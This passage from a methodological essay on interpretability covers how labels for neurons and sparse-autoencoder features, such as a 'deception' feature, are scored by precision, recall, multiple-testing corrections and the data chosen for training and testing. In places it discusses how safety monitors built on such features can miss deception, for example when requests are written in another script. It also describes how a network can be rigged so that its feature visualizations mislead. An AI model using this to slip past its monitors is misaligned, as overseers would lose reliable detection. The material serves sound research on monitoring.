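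Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that many other properties meet the same requirement. In one experiment, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "banana" to a random half of the prompts and "shed" to the other half, and the method often separated the prompts by the added word instead of by the review's sentiment. In another, a character called Alice gave an opinion on the answer, and the method tended to find Alice's opinion.

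The "banana" result is especially instructive because the two prompts in each pair contained the same added word. If the word had simply added a fixed amount to the activations, it would have cancelled out when the probe compared the two answers. It could affect the comparison only by changing the difference between them:

$$(h_{\text{positive, banana}} - h_{\text{negative, banana}}) - (h_{\text{positive, shed}} - h_{\text{negative, shed}}) \neq 0$$

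This is the same kind of interaction as in the naming experiment, with words in place of tasks. Matching the prompts in each pair removed the word's main effect but not its interaction with the answer.

Refusal is a more recent example. Models trained for safety usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a contrast between the two kinds of request mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the tokens between the request and the reply grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Researchers who simply contrasted harmful and harmless requests at those later tokens could therefore have labeled a direction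 "harmful" when it had more to do with refusing.

The four groups in that study resemble a factorial design, but the experimenters could not assign refusals at random. Harmful requests that a model accepts may be unusual in other ways, such as being vague or indirect, and these differences could also affect the activations.

### Matched prompts and factorial sets

The simplest fix is to match the prompts, so that each pair has the same topic, format and length and differs in as few words as possible. This removes the kind of error that made fiction look like deception. It would also have improved the experiment in which Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself and set aside features that were also active for a question about the weather. A question about how the model feels is about an AI, but it also mentions feelings and addresses someone personally, and a question about the weather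 does none of these. Asking how a bus driver feels would have controlled better for the mention of feelings.

Close matching can limit how widely a result applies. If every pair uses the same sentence with one word changed, the contrast shows what the word does in that sentence but may reveal little about other settings, as the threshold neuron above illustrates. Some properties are also hard to change on their own. A deceptive reply usually requires a speaker who knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, so a prompt that removes the deception may also remove the motive.

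A factorial prompt set deals with known confounds by crossing them with the property of interest. For the neuron that responded to fiction, a balanced set would have these average activations:

| | Not fiction | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 5 |
| Deceptive | 1 | 6 |

Deception now raises activation by 1 in both columns, and the misleading difference of 4 is gone. If deceptive fiction averaged 10 instead of 6, deception would raise activation by 1 outside fiction and by 5 within it. A researcher would then know not to use the neuron as a general sign of deception, however large its average response.

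Crossing six two-valued properties takes 64 kinds of prompt, which would be impractical in a scanner but is easy with a language model. Researchers can also borrow the idea of a conjunction by repeating a contrast in stories, emails and computer code and keeping only the components that respond in all three.

These designs control only for properties that somebody has thought of, and each cell needs prompts that really belong there. Deciding whether a poker bluff counts as "deceptive" requires a definition of deception. He et al. observe that interpretability research has concentrated on which parts of a network implement a behaviour and paid less attention to questions such as what lying would mean for an AI system. Two teams with different definitions could each build balanced prompt sets, find different components, and label both "deception".

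## From activating prompts to a label: how selective network components are

In a prompt contrast, researchers start with a property, such as deception, and look for components that respond to it. To label network components, they usually work in the opposite order. They start with a component, collect the passages that activate it most strongly (often about 20), and have a person or a language model write a label for what those passages have in common. They can then score the label by testing how well it predicts the component's activity.

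A language model asked to label a component will nearly always supply a label, even if the component's activity has no simple description. Only the scoring can distinguish accurate labels from merely plausible ones.

### Precision and recall

A label can be wrong in two ways. The component may be active on inputs that don't fit the label, or inactive on inputs that do. If $L$ means that an input fits the label and $A$ means that the component is active, the usual measures are

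$$\text{precision} = P(L \mid A), \qquad \text{recall} = P(A \mid L), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$F_1$ is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Precision corresponds to P(process | activation), and recall to P(activation | process). The match is imperfect because $L$ describes the text the model reads, which may be about deception even if the model is not deceiving anyone.

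The strongest passages reveal little about either measure. Suppose 50,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million fit the label "deception", and a feature with that label is active on 100,000 tokens (invented figures):

| Activation | Active tokens | Tokens that fit the label | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Others above 5 | 980 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 to 5 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 50% |
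| Below 1 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 14,420 | 14% |

The label fits everything the researcher read but only 14% of the feature's activations. Recall is 14,420 out of 50,000, or 29%, and $F_1$ is 0.19. Counting the feature as active only when its activation is above 5 would raise precision to 92% but lower recall to below 2%.

This feature has a Bayes factor of about 34, which is strong evidence under Jeffreys' convention. Yet about six in seven of its activations are on text that does not fit the label, because only 0.5% of the corpus fits the label. Precision is a posterior probability, so it depends on the label's base rate and means little without it.

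### Labels written by GPT-4

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at the AI company OpenAI automated both the labelling of neurons and the scoring of those labels. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label for the neuron. It then used the label to guess the neuron's activation at each token of a set of texts. The label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

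OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The vast majority of these labels scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neuron's response to them. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the label only describes a correlation.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 from the best of these labels, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label.

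The neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels (a recall of 0.64, as defined above), and 50% of the inputs that activated them fit the labels (a precision of 0.50). Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of activity, not activity as a sign of the label. The average $F_1$ was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random. For example, a neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and it was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

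These labels are therefore informative, but half of the activations did not fit them. GPT-4 also did not give better labels higher scores, since the correlation between its scores and $F_1$ was −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 scores fell between 0.8 and 1 and so varied little.

The bigger problem is how Bills and colleagues chose the texts for scoring. They used ten per neuron, five with top activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label looks right. The error can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share $r$ of the corpus does, the probability of that is

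$$1 - (1 - r)^5 \approx 5r$$

If one text in 1,000 would reveal the error, the chance that the five texts include one is about 0.5%. The five texts can also miss weak activations on unrelated text. If a neuron is weakly active on 2% of texts that have nothing to do with its label, the chance that any of them will be among the five is only about 10%.

### Precision at different strengths

Measuring precision at every level of activation requires a way to classify very large numbers of tokens. Anthropic's first large study of sparse autoencoders, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, solved this by choosing features that a computer could check. One responded to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Those figures are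 enough to calculate Bayes factors:

| Activity of the feature | Precision | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Any activity | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

Even the weakest activity is far better evidence of Arabic script than activity in Broca's area is of language, for which the factor was 2.3. But Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked features that were easy to analyse. Their model also had only one layer, and a script is a much simpler property than deception.

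Recall was lower. In a random sample of text, the feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), so someone monitoring only that feature would have missed them. A second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

The computer checks also made mistakes. Another feature responded to DNA sequences, but the program that identified DNA missed sequences with spaces or punctuation, so some of the feature's apparent errors were errors in the test.

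Templeton and colleagues applied the same standard to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. According to Towards AI's summary, they wanted to establish that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature fell short of that standard at its weaker activations, which occurred on other monuments and bridges. No program can recognise most of the concepts in that study from the characters alone, so a person or a language model has to judge whether each passage fits the concept.

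A judge's errors matter most when researchers estimate the recall of a rare concept. Suppose a judge for the invented "deception" feature accepts 95% of the tokens that fit the label but also 5% of those that do not. Because only 0.5% of tokens fit, the judge will accept about eleven times as many tokens as it should. Most of the wrongly accepted tokens do not activate the feature, so its recall will appear to be 3% instead of 29%.

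### Measuring sensitivity with new text

Researchers can generate new examples instead of searching a corpus for rare ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this for thousands of features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they took 15 short excerpts that activated it from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were the strongest activators, and five were drawn at random with a preference for stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini read the excerpts and wrote ten new texts with the property they shared. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

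The method uses no labels. In early trials, giving the model an automatically written label as well as the excerpts made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues suspect that some labels were too general, which is another reason to distrust untested labels.

They applied two filters before measuring anything. A feature had to have at least 15 activating excerpts in the 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features. At least 90% of its excerpts also had to activate it after the researchers cut them down to about ten tokens on either side of the activation, which excluded features that depend on longer passages. The main results are for sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

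| Features in the dictionary | Features excluded by the filters | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% | 0.92–0.94 |
| 1 million | 79% | 0.85–0.87 |

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, and the same trend appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. One known cause is feature absorption. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a "maths" feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra if a more specific "algebra" feature is active. Larger dictionaries have room for more of these specific features. Sensitivity was higher in autoencoders that allowed more features to be active at once.

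Some features with apparently excellent labels had low sensitivity. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the features that passed the filters scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

Low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor examples. To check, people compared individual texts with a feature's real excerpts without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Most of the failures were therefore due to the feature rather than to poor examples.

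Averages of around 0.9 still don't measure how well labels work. The filters removed most features from the largest dictionaries, and the remaining ones were probably simpler. The new texts also imitated excerpts that mostly had strong activations. If the excerpts for a "deception" feature were all about people lying to the police, the new texts would be too, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 while staying inactive for every other kind of deception. Its recall for the label "deception" would be low. Sensitivity also doesn't measure precision, because the method never tests texts that should leave the feature inactive.

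A real model's true features are unknown, so it is difficult to tell whether a low score comes from the autoencoder, the label or the test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. They then treated each autoencoder feature as a classifier for the known feature it most resembled. None of the designs they tested was perfect, and changing the number of features active at once traded precision against recall. The autoencoder's errors would therefore affect even a perfectly worded label.

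### Labels for image networks

Researchers label neurons in image networks in much the same way, using images instead of passages. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) score a label by the probability that a random image matching the label activates the neuron more than a random image that doesn't match. A score of 1 means the neuron separates the two groups of images perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

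This score uses every level of activation. It does not depend on the label's base rate, so a neuron can have a high score but low precision. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for 90% of the images that fit a label and 10% of the others. Its score is 0.90, counting ties as half. But if the label fits only 0.3% of images, only 2.6% of the images that turn the neuron on fit the label.

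Narrow labels tended to score best. For one neuron, the label "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and scored 0.96, while a broader label for vehicles other than cars covered 1.6% and scored 0.82. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring label may therefore describe only part of what activates the neuron.

Bykov and colleagues also tested their method on the output neurons of image classifiers, where each neuron's correct class is known. In three networks that sort images into 1,000 classes, their method found the right class for 73–87% of output neurons, while an earlier method found it for about 19%. Neurons in the middle of a network have no known correct label to check against, and there is no reason to expect their labels to be more accurate.

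*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of each label with new images. The researchers first discard neurons whose strongest responses do not stand out from their typical ones. They sort the images that most strongly activate each remaining neuron into groups and find labels for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures from each label, and the researchers count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

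The images that most activated one neuron seemed to fit both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures generated from the first label activated the neuron strongly 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second, so the first label was probably wrong.

On average, labels from this procedure passed the test 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. The comparison overstates the new procedure's advantage, because Ji and colleagues discard labels that score below the initial average and then recalculate the average from the rest. Without verification, the average was 73%.

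The test also measures recall rather than precision, though the cut-off makes it possible to estimate precision. By construction, each neuron is strongly active on 1% of ordinary images. If generated pictures resemble real ones, precision for strong activations is

$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A)} = \frac{0.98 \times P(L)}{0.01}$$

Precision would be 49% if 0.5% of ordinary images showed a curly coat, but about 10% if only 0.1% did. In the second case, the neuron would also have to respond strongly to other things.

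### Images made to activate a neuron

Researchers can start from a random pattern instead of real images and adjust it step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The result, a feature visualization, often looks like a picture of what the neuron detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls the network can make these pictures show almost anything.

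They added a small circuit with a classifier that distinguished ordinary images from the artificial ones that appear during visualization with 99.5% accuracy. On ordinary images, the altered neuron behaved as before. During visualization, the circuit switched the neuron to a different response, which could make the resulting picture the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy at naming the main object in an image fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualizations and left accuracy unchanged.

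Visualizations can also mislead in networks that nobody has altered. Geirhos and colleagues compared how such a network processed visualizations and real photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of its layers, a visualization of a crocodile produced activity no closer to the activity for crocodile photographs than to the activity for photographs of other things. In another standard network, they found 156 channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image) that were inactive on every training image. Visualizations of these channels looked as normal as any others. A label based on one of them would have a recall of zero on the training images.

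A feature visualization can therefore suggest a label but not confirm it. The 2026 procedure generates less extreme images, since they are meant to look realistic, but these can also differ from the images a network normally processes. When Ji and colleagues tried their procedure on a network trained on satellite images, the generated images looked very different from the real ones, and the average fell to 75%.

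### Searching thousands of components

Researchers who want a component for a particular concept often search the whole network for it. If they test 32,768 features for a link with positive film reviews and accept any with a p-value below 0.05, about 1,640 will pass by chance even if none has a real link. The same problem arises when researchers search many labels for one neuron. Bykov and colleagues chose from 1,473 basic labels, and about seven of these would reach a p-value below 0.005 for a neuron unrelated to any of them. Their significance test is therefore much more convincing for a label chosen in advance than for the best match from such a search.

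The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used it to test whether any neurons respond to single diagnoses. Knauer and Rodner studied a model that makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records, and compared each of its 2,304 neurons with each diagnostic code. In one task, the neuron most strongly associated with transport accidents had a corrected p-value of 1.00. Some neuron has to rank first for every code, so ranking first is weak evidence by itself. The strongest pairs of neuron and code were significant in only two of the four tasks, and no single code accounted for more than 73% of any neuron's total association.

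The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, so it can be too strict for a large search. An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected. Enkhbayar (2025) did this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* for 512 highly active features in a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

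The method, called knockoffs, gives each feature an artificial copy. The copies have the same correlations with the other features but carry no extra information about whether a review is positive. A classifier then receives both versions and gives each a weight. For each feature $j$, let $W_j$ be the size of the original's weight minus that of its copy. If a feature has no link with sentiment, its copy is as likely to win as the original. The number of copies that win by a margin of at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many originals win by that much through luck. Enkhbayar used the smallest margin for which

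$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This selected 129 features. At most 11 copies can have won by the same margin, because 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the method does not support the claim about the 75%. It limits false positives among the features it selects, but it may miss any number of real associations, especially where several features carry the same information. The limit on false positives is also only approximate here, because the copies come from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas feature activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Finally, a selected feature's link with sentiment does not show that any particular label for it is right.

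### The same method on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found voxels whose activity appeared to reflect the emotions in the pictures. Such a correction removes chance findings, but some misleading results are far too consistent to be chance.

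The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from random language models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature can respond to a word or group of words even if the network has learned nothing about them. A label such as "days of the week" might then score well because of regularities in the text.

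The paper recommends running the whole analysis on many randomised versions of the network. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits, and $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher could use a label's $F_1$ as $T$, as long as the random networks go through the same feature search and labelling procedure.

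The paper's own experiments used probes instead of labels. Probes trained on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. The model's final layers clearly beat a version with everything randomised except the initial representation of each token.

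A network can fail this test and still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already present in the individual words and survives random processing. A feature for Arabic script might fail for the same reason and still be an excellent detector of Arabic script, but it could not support the claim that the model learned to recognise the script. Passing the test shows that training made a difference, but not that the label describes that difference correctly.

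### What a label must pass to serve as a premise

Before a label such as "deception" can serve as the second premise of Poldrack's schema, it should pass these tests:

1. Its wording is definite enough for independent judges to agree on which inputs fit, and the researchers fix it before they test it on new data.
2. Its precision is known at the strength of activation that the inference will rely on. A random sample of 100 activations in each range is enough to estimate this to within about ten percentage points.
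3. Its recall is known for inputs that researchers chose because they fit the label, including kinds that were missing from the top passages.
4. The component is mostly inactive on near misses. For "deception", these include honest mistakes, warnings about scams and discussions of lying.
5. Its score holds up after correction for the number of components and labels searched, and beats the scores that the same procedure produces on random networks.

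An inference from activity depends mainly on the second and fourth tests, and an inference from inactivity depends on the third. With a recall of 29%, the invented "deception" feature is inactive on 71% of the tokens that fit its label and on 99% of the others. Inactivity therefore has a Bayes factor of about 0.72 and would lower the probability of deception only from 0.50 to 0.42, which would give a safety team little reassurance.

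Even a label that passes every test only describes what activates a component, not whether the model uses it. Huang and colleagues found little or no sign that changing the neurons in their study affected the model's output in the way the labels implied. The test results also apply only to inputs like those tested, so the premise should be as specific as the measurements, such as "in this kind of text, 92% of activations above 5 fit the label" rather than "this is the deception feature."

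## Choosing the inputs on which a network component is judged

A feature's label can be accurate on one collection of text and nearly useless on another, even if the feature responds to each input in the same way. Suppose a feature labeled "legal citations" is active on 90% of legal citations, 2% of code comments and nothing else. In a law library's documents, 5% of inputs are citations and 1% are code comments. In a software company's files, 0.01% are citations and 40% are comments. The label is then correct for about 99.6% of the inputs that activate the feature in the library's documents, but only about 1.1% of those in the company's files.

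| | Law library | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that activate the feature | 4.5% of inputs | 0.009% of inputs |
| Comments that activate the feature | 0.02% of inputs | 0.8% of inputs |
| Share of activations that are citations | 99.6% | 1.1% |

A researcher at the library would label the feature "legal citations". A researcher at the software company who read twenty random activations would have an 80% chance of seeing only code comments. That researcher might label the feature "code comments", even though it is inactive on 98% of code comments.

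Recall for the label "legal citations" is 90% at both the library and the software company. The Bayes factor, which depends on the mix of other inputs, is about 4,300 at the library and about 110 at the software company, where comments are much more common.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

The best-known demonstration of this problem predates sparse autoencoders for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the language model BERT and read the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and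 briefcases.

Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top tens, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Arbitrary directions in BERT's activation space did just as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their top-ten sentence lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is mainly because similar sentences lie close together in that space and each dataset occupies its own region. So the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other, and they will differ from one dataset to the next. A shared theme in a neuron's top ten is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

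Within a single dataset, for 23–30% of the word and neuron pairs checked, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four datasets.

A more varied corpus may not solve the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion partly because its prompts came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of prompts included text from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text. This was common in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of two datasets, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every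 top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a top ten from the combined data would have shown only one dataset's pattern.

### The data that train the autoencoder

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders choose data to train the autoencoder, to write labels for its features, and to test or use those labels. The three datasets can be very different. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an autoencoder trained on documents from GPT-4o's pretraining data to study chat conversations. If a label failed in such a conversation, the autoencoder might never have learned the relevant feature, the label might have described only documents, or the mix of inputs might have been different.

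*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 report, isolates the effect of the training data by comparing two autoencoders for the same layer of a small chat model. Each was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings, one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On chats, the chat-trained autoencoder accounted for 81% of the variance in the model's activations and the Pile-trained one for 75%. On the Pile, the chat-trained autoencoder accounted for 74% and the Pile-trained one for 81%.

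The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, which mixes harmfulness with refusal, and tried to rebuild it from a few features. The Pile-trained autoencoder needed more than 32 features to do better than one feature from the chat-trained autoencoder. That chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest Pile feature was often active on words such as "bomb", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general.

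The report used only one autoencoder per dataset, so it is hard to say how much the features differ because of the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) changed only the random starting weights, and just 30% of the features in one autoencoder with 131,000 features reappeared. Researchers therefore need several autoencoders per dataset to see whether features differ more between datasets than between autoencoders trained on the same dataset.

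The amount of data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of features that closely matched those of the full-data autoencoder rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction often approached the full-data level with much less data, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well before its features have stabilized.

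One response is to train autoencoders on the kind of text that matters for the task. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, used 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their autoencoders explained up to 20% more variance than general ones, and their features included one for infectious mononucleosis. But specialised training can also teach an autoencoder the format of its examples. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, adapted an autoencoder to physics by training it repeatedly on a small set of physics papers. It then performed better on similar papers but worse on physics questions written as instructions. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) avoids outside datasets by using text that the model generates, though this could leave out things that the model often reads but rarely writes.

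### The data from which the label is written

A label can also be too broad because the examples used to write it covered too few kinds of input. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. A program can convert one script to the other without changing the words, so any difference in a feature's response must come from the script.

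Karne took 300 sentences and selected features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described meaning. In the deepest layer tested, these features were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

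The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne chose features that had already responded to the English sentences. This choice does not affect the comparison of the two scripts. Labels from two different language models gave nearly the same results, which suggests that better-worded labels based on the same examples would not have helped much. Karne concludes that a label describes how a feature behaves on the inputs the model has seen most. A safety team that monitored a "deception" feature tested only in English could therefore miss more deception in Serbian than in English, and could not tell this from the label.

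Evidence on changes of topic is more mixed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used feature labels to search for texts with a given property, such as repetitive output. Writing new labels from the Pile and from chats improved the search on similar texts, which suggests that labels work best on data similar to the data they were written from. In another test, however, labels written from chats had similar $F_1$ scores on Pile documents, biology abstracts and replies from GPT-5.

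That second result is encouraging, but it covers only 100 features, each active in more than 10% of the documents. Such common features provide many examples of what activates them, so their labels are probably the least likely to fail on new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined a narrower concept, whether a question is answerable, and found that features transferred inconsistently between datasets.

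### The data on which the label is tested

The simplest check is to test a label on text that was not used to write it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does this for medical search by scoring feature descriptions on collections that the autoencoder was not trained on. Which new text to use depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Test inputs | What they can show | What they leave out |
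|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | What activates the feature across much of what the model learned from | Chat formats, and kinds of text that are rare in the corpus |
| Chat logs | What activates it in conversation | Other uses of the model, and users unlike those in the logs |
| Deployment traffic | How often the label is right where people will rely on it | Rare cases, and changes in how people use the model |
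| Sets balanced by concept | Whether the feature separates a concept from chosen alternatives | How common the concept is |
| Generated inputs | How the feature responds to chosen kinds of text, including near misses | How common each kind is, and kinds that nobody thought of |
| Adversarial inputs | Whether someone can make the label fail | How often it fails in ordinary use |

Balanced test sets are convenient, but they distort precision. Suppose half of the test passages fit a label and half do not, and the feature is active on 90% of the first half and 2% of the second. Recall is 90%, as it would be in ordinary text of the same kind. Precision on the test set is 0.90/0.92, or 98%, but if only one passage in 1,000 fits the label in real use, precision there will be about 4%.

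Balancing by activity has the opposite effect. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 passages from the stronger half of a feature's activations and an equal number of inactive passages. Suppose the label fits 58 of 64 active passages and 3 of 64 inactive ones. The precision of 91% is a fair estimate for strong activations. Recall appears to be 58/61, or 95%, but if the feature is active on only one passage in 1,000, the 64 inactive passages represent the other 999, and recall is about 2%. Both designs use even odds, like Neurosynth's prior of 0.5, instead of the frequencies in a real collection.

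Generated inputs can show how a feature responds to a particular kind of text. The agents in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, propose competing labels for a feature and write prompts that test them. For the legal feature, an agent could write hundreds of citations, code comments and history-book footnotes, and measure how often each kind activates the feature. The agent would still need real text to find out how common each kind is.

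Inputs designed purely to maximise activity are harder to interpret. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, adjusted artificial inputs to activate each of 924 neurons as strongly as possible. The average activation was 42.5, compared with 1.3 for each neuron's most activating word. They take this as a reason to doubt labels based on words, because words use only about 3% of a neuron's range. But the artificial inputs did not resemble any word, so BERT would not receive them in normal use, and a label for ordinary text does not need to cover them.

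Adversarial inputs are different because somebody might send them in practice. A user who knows that a monitor works poorly on Serbian Cyrillic can write every request in that script. The monitor's average recall on last month's traffic would then be a poor estimate of its recall for that user.

### Top activations and the full range

Researchers also have to decide which activations to read, and they usually choose the strongest. A fixed number of these makes up a smaller share of a feature's activations as the corpus grows. For the invented "deception" feature, the top twenty made up 0.02% of all activations. In a corpus a thousand times larger, the top twenty would make up 0.00002%. They might look even more consistent, but the researcher would learn less from them about a typical activation.

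Many newer methods sample more widely. O'Neill and colleagues rank a feature's activations by strength and take examples from each tenth of the range. Jiang and colleagues show the labelling model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) also proposes guidelines for writing labels that fit a broader set of activating text.

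A sample from the full range gives the right overall precision only if each part counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a researcher reads 100 activations of the "deception" feature from each of three ranges:

| Activation | Share of all activations | Sampled activations that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 1% | 92 of 100 |
| 1 to 5 | 9% | 50 of 100 |
| Below 1 | 90% | 10 of 100 |

Pooling the samples gives a precision of 152/300, or 51%. Weighting them by their shares gives the correct figure:

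$$0.01 \times 0.92 + 0.09 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.10 \approx 0.14$$

The full range of activations isn't always the right choice. If a monitor raises an alarm only when the activation is above 5, the relevant figure is 92%. A label broad enough to also cover the other 99% of activations might be too vague to be useful.

A sample of activations, however wide, cannot reveal inputs that should have activated the feature but did not. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) connects this limitation with the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. A very broad label can fit nearly all the activations a researcher reads, but also a lot of text on which the feature is inactive. For example, if a feature activates on legal citations, the label "formal writing" would fit every one of them. Researchers can rule out that label only by checking formal writing that does not activate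 the feature.

### Inputs on which a feature has never been active

A feature may seem not to respond to a kind of input simply because the test included so few examples. If the true activation rate for some kind of input is $r$, the chance of seeing no activity in $n$ independent examples is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rates that are still plausible:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

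Suppose the test of the legal feature included ten chemical formulas, and none of them activated the feature. The upper limit is 26%, so the feature could be active on a quarter of all formulas. This would hardly matter in a law library. In a chemical company's files, where 30% of inputs might be formulas and 0.1% citations, the precision of "legal citations" could be close to 100% if formulas never activate the feature, or about 1% if a quarter of them do.

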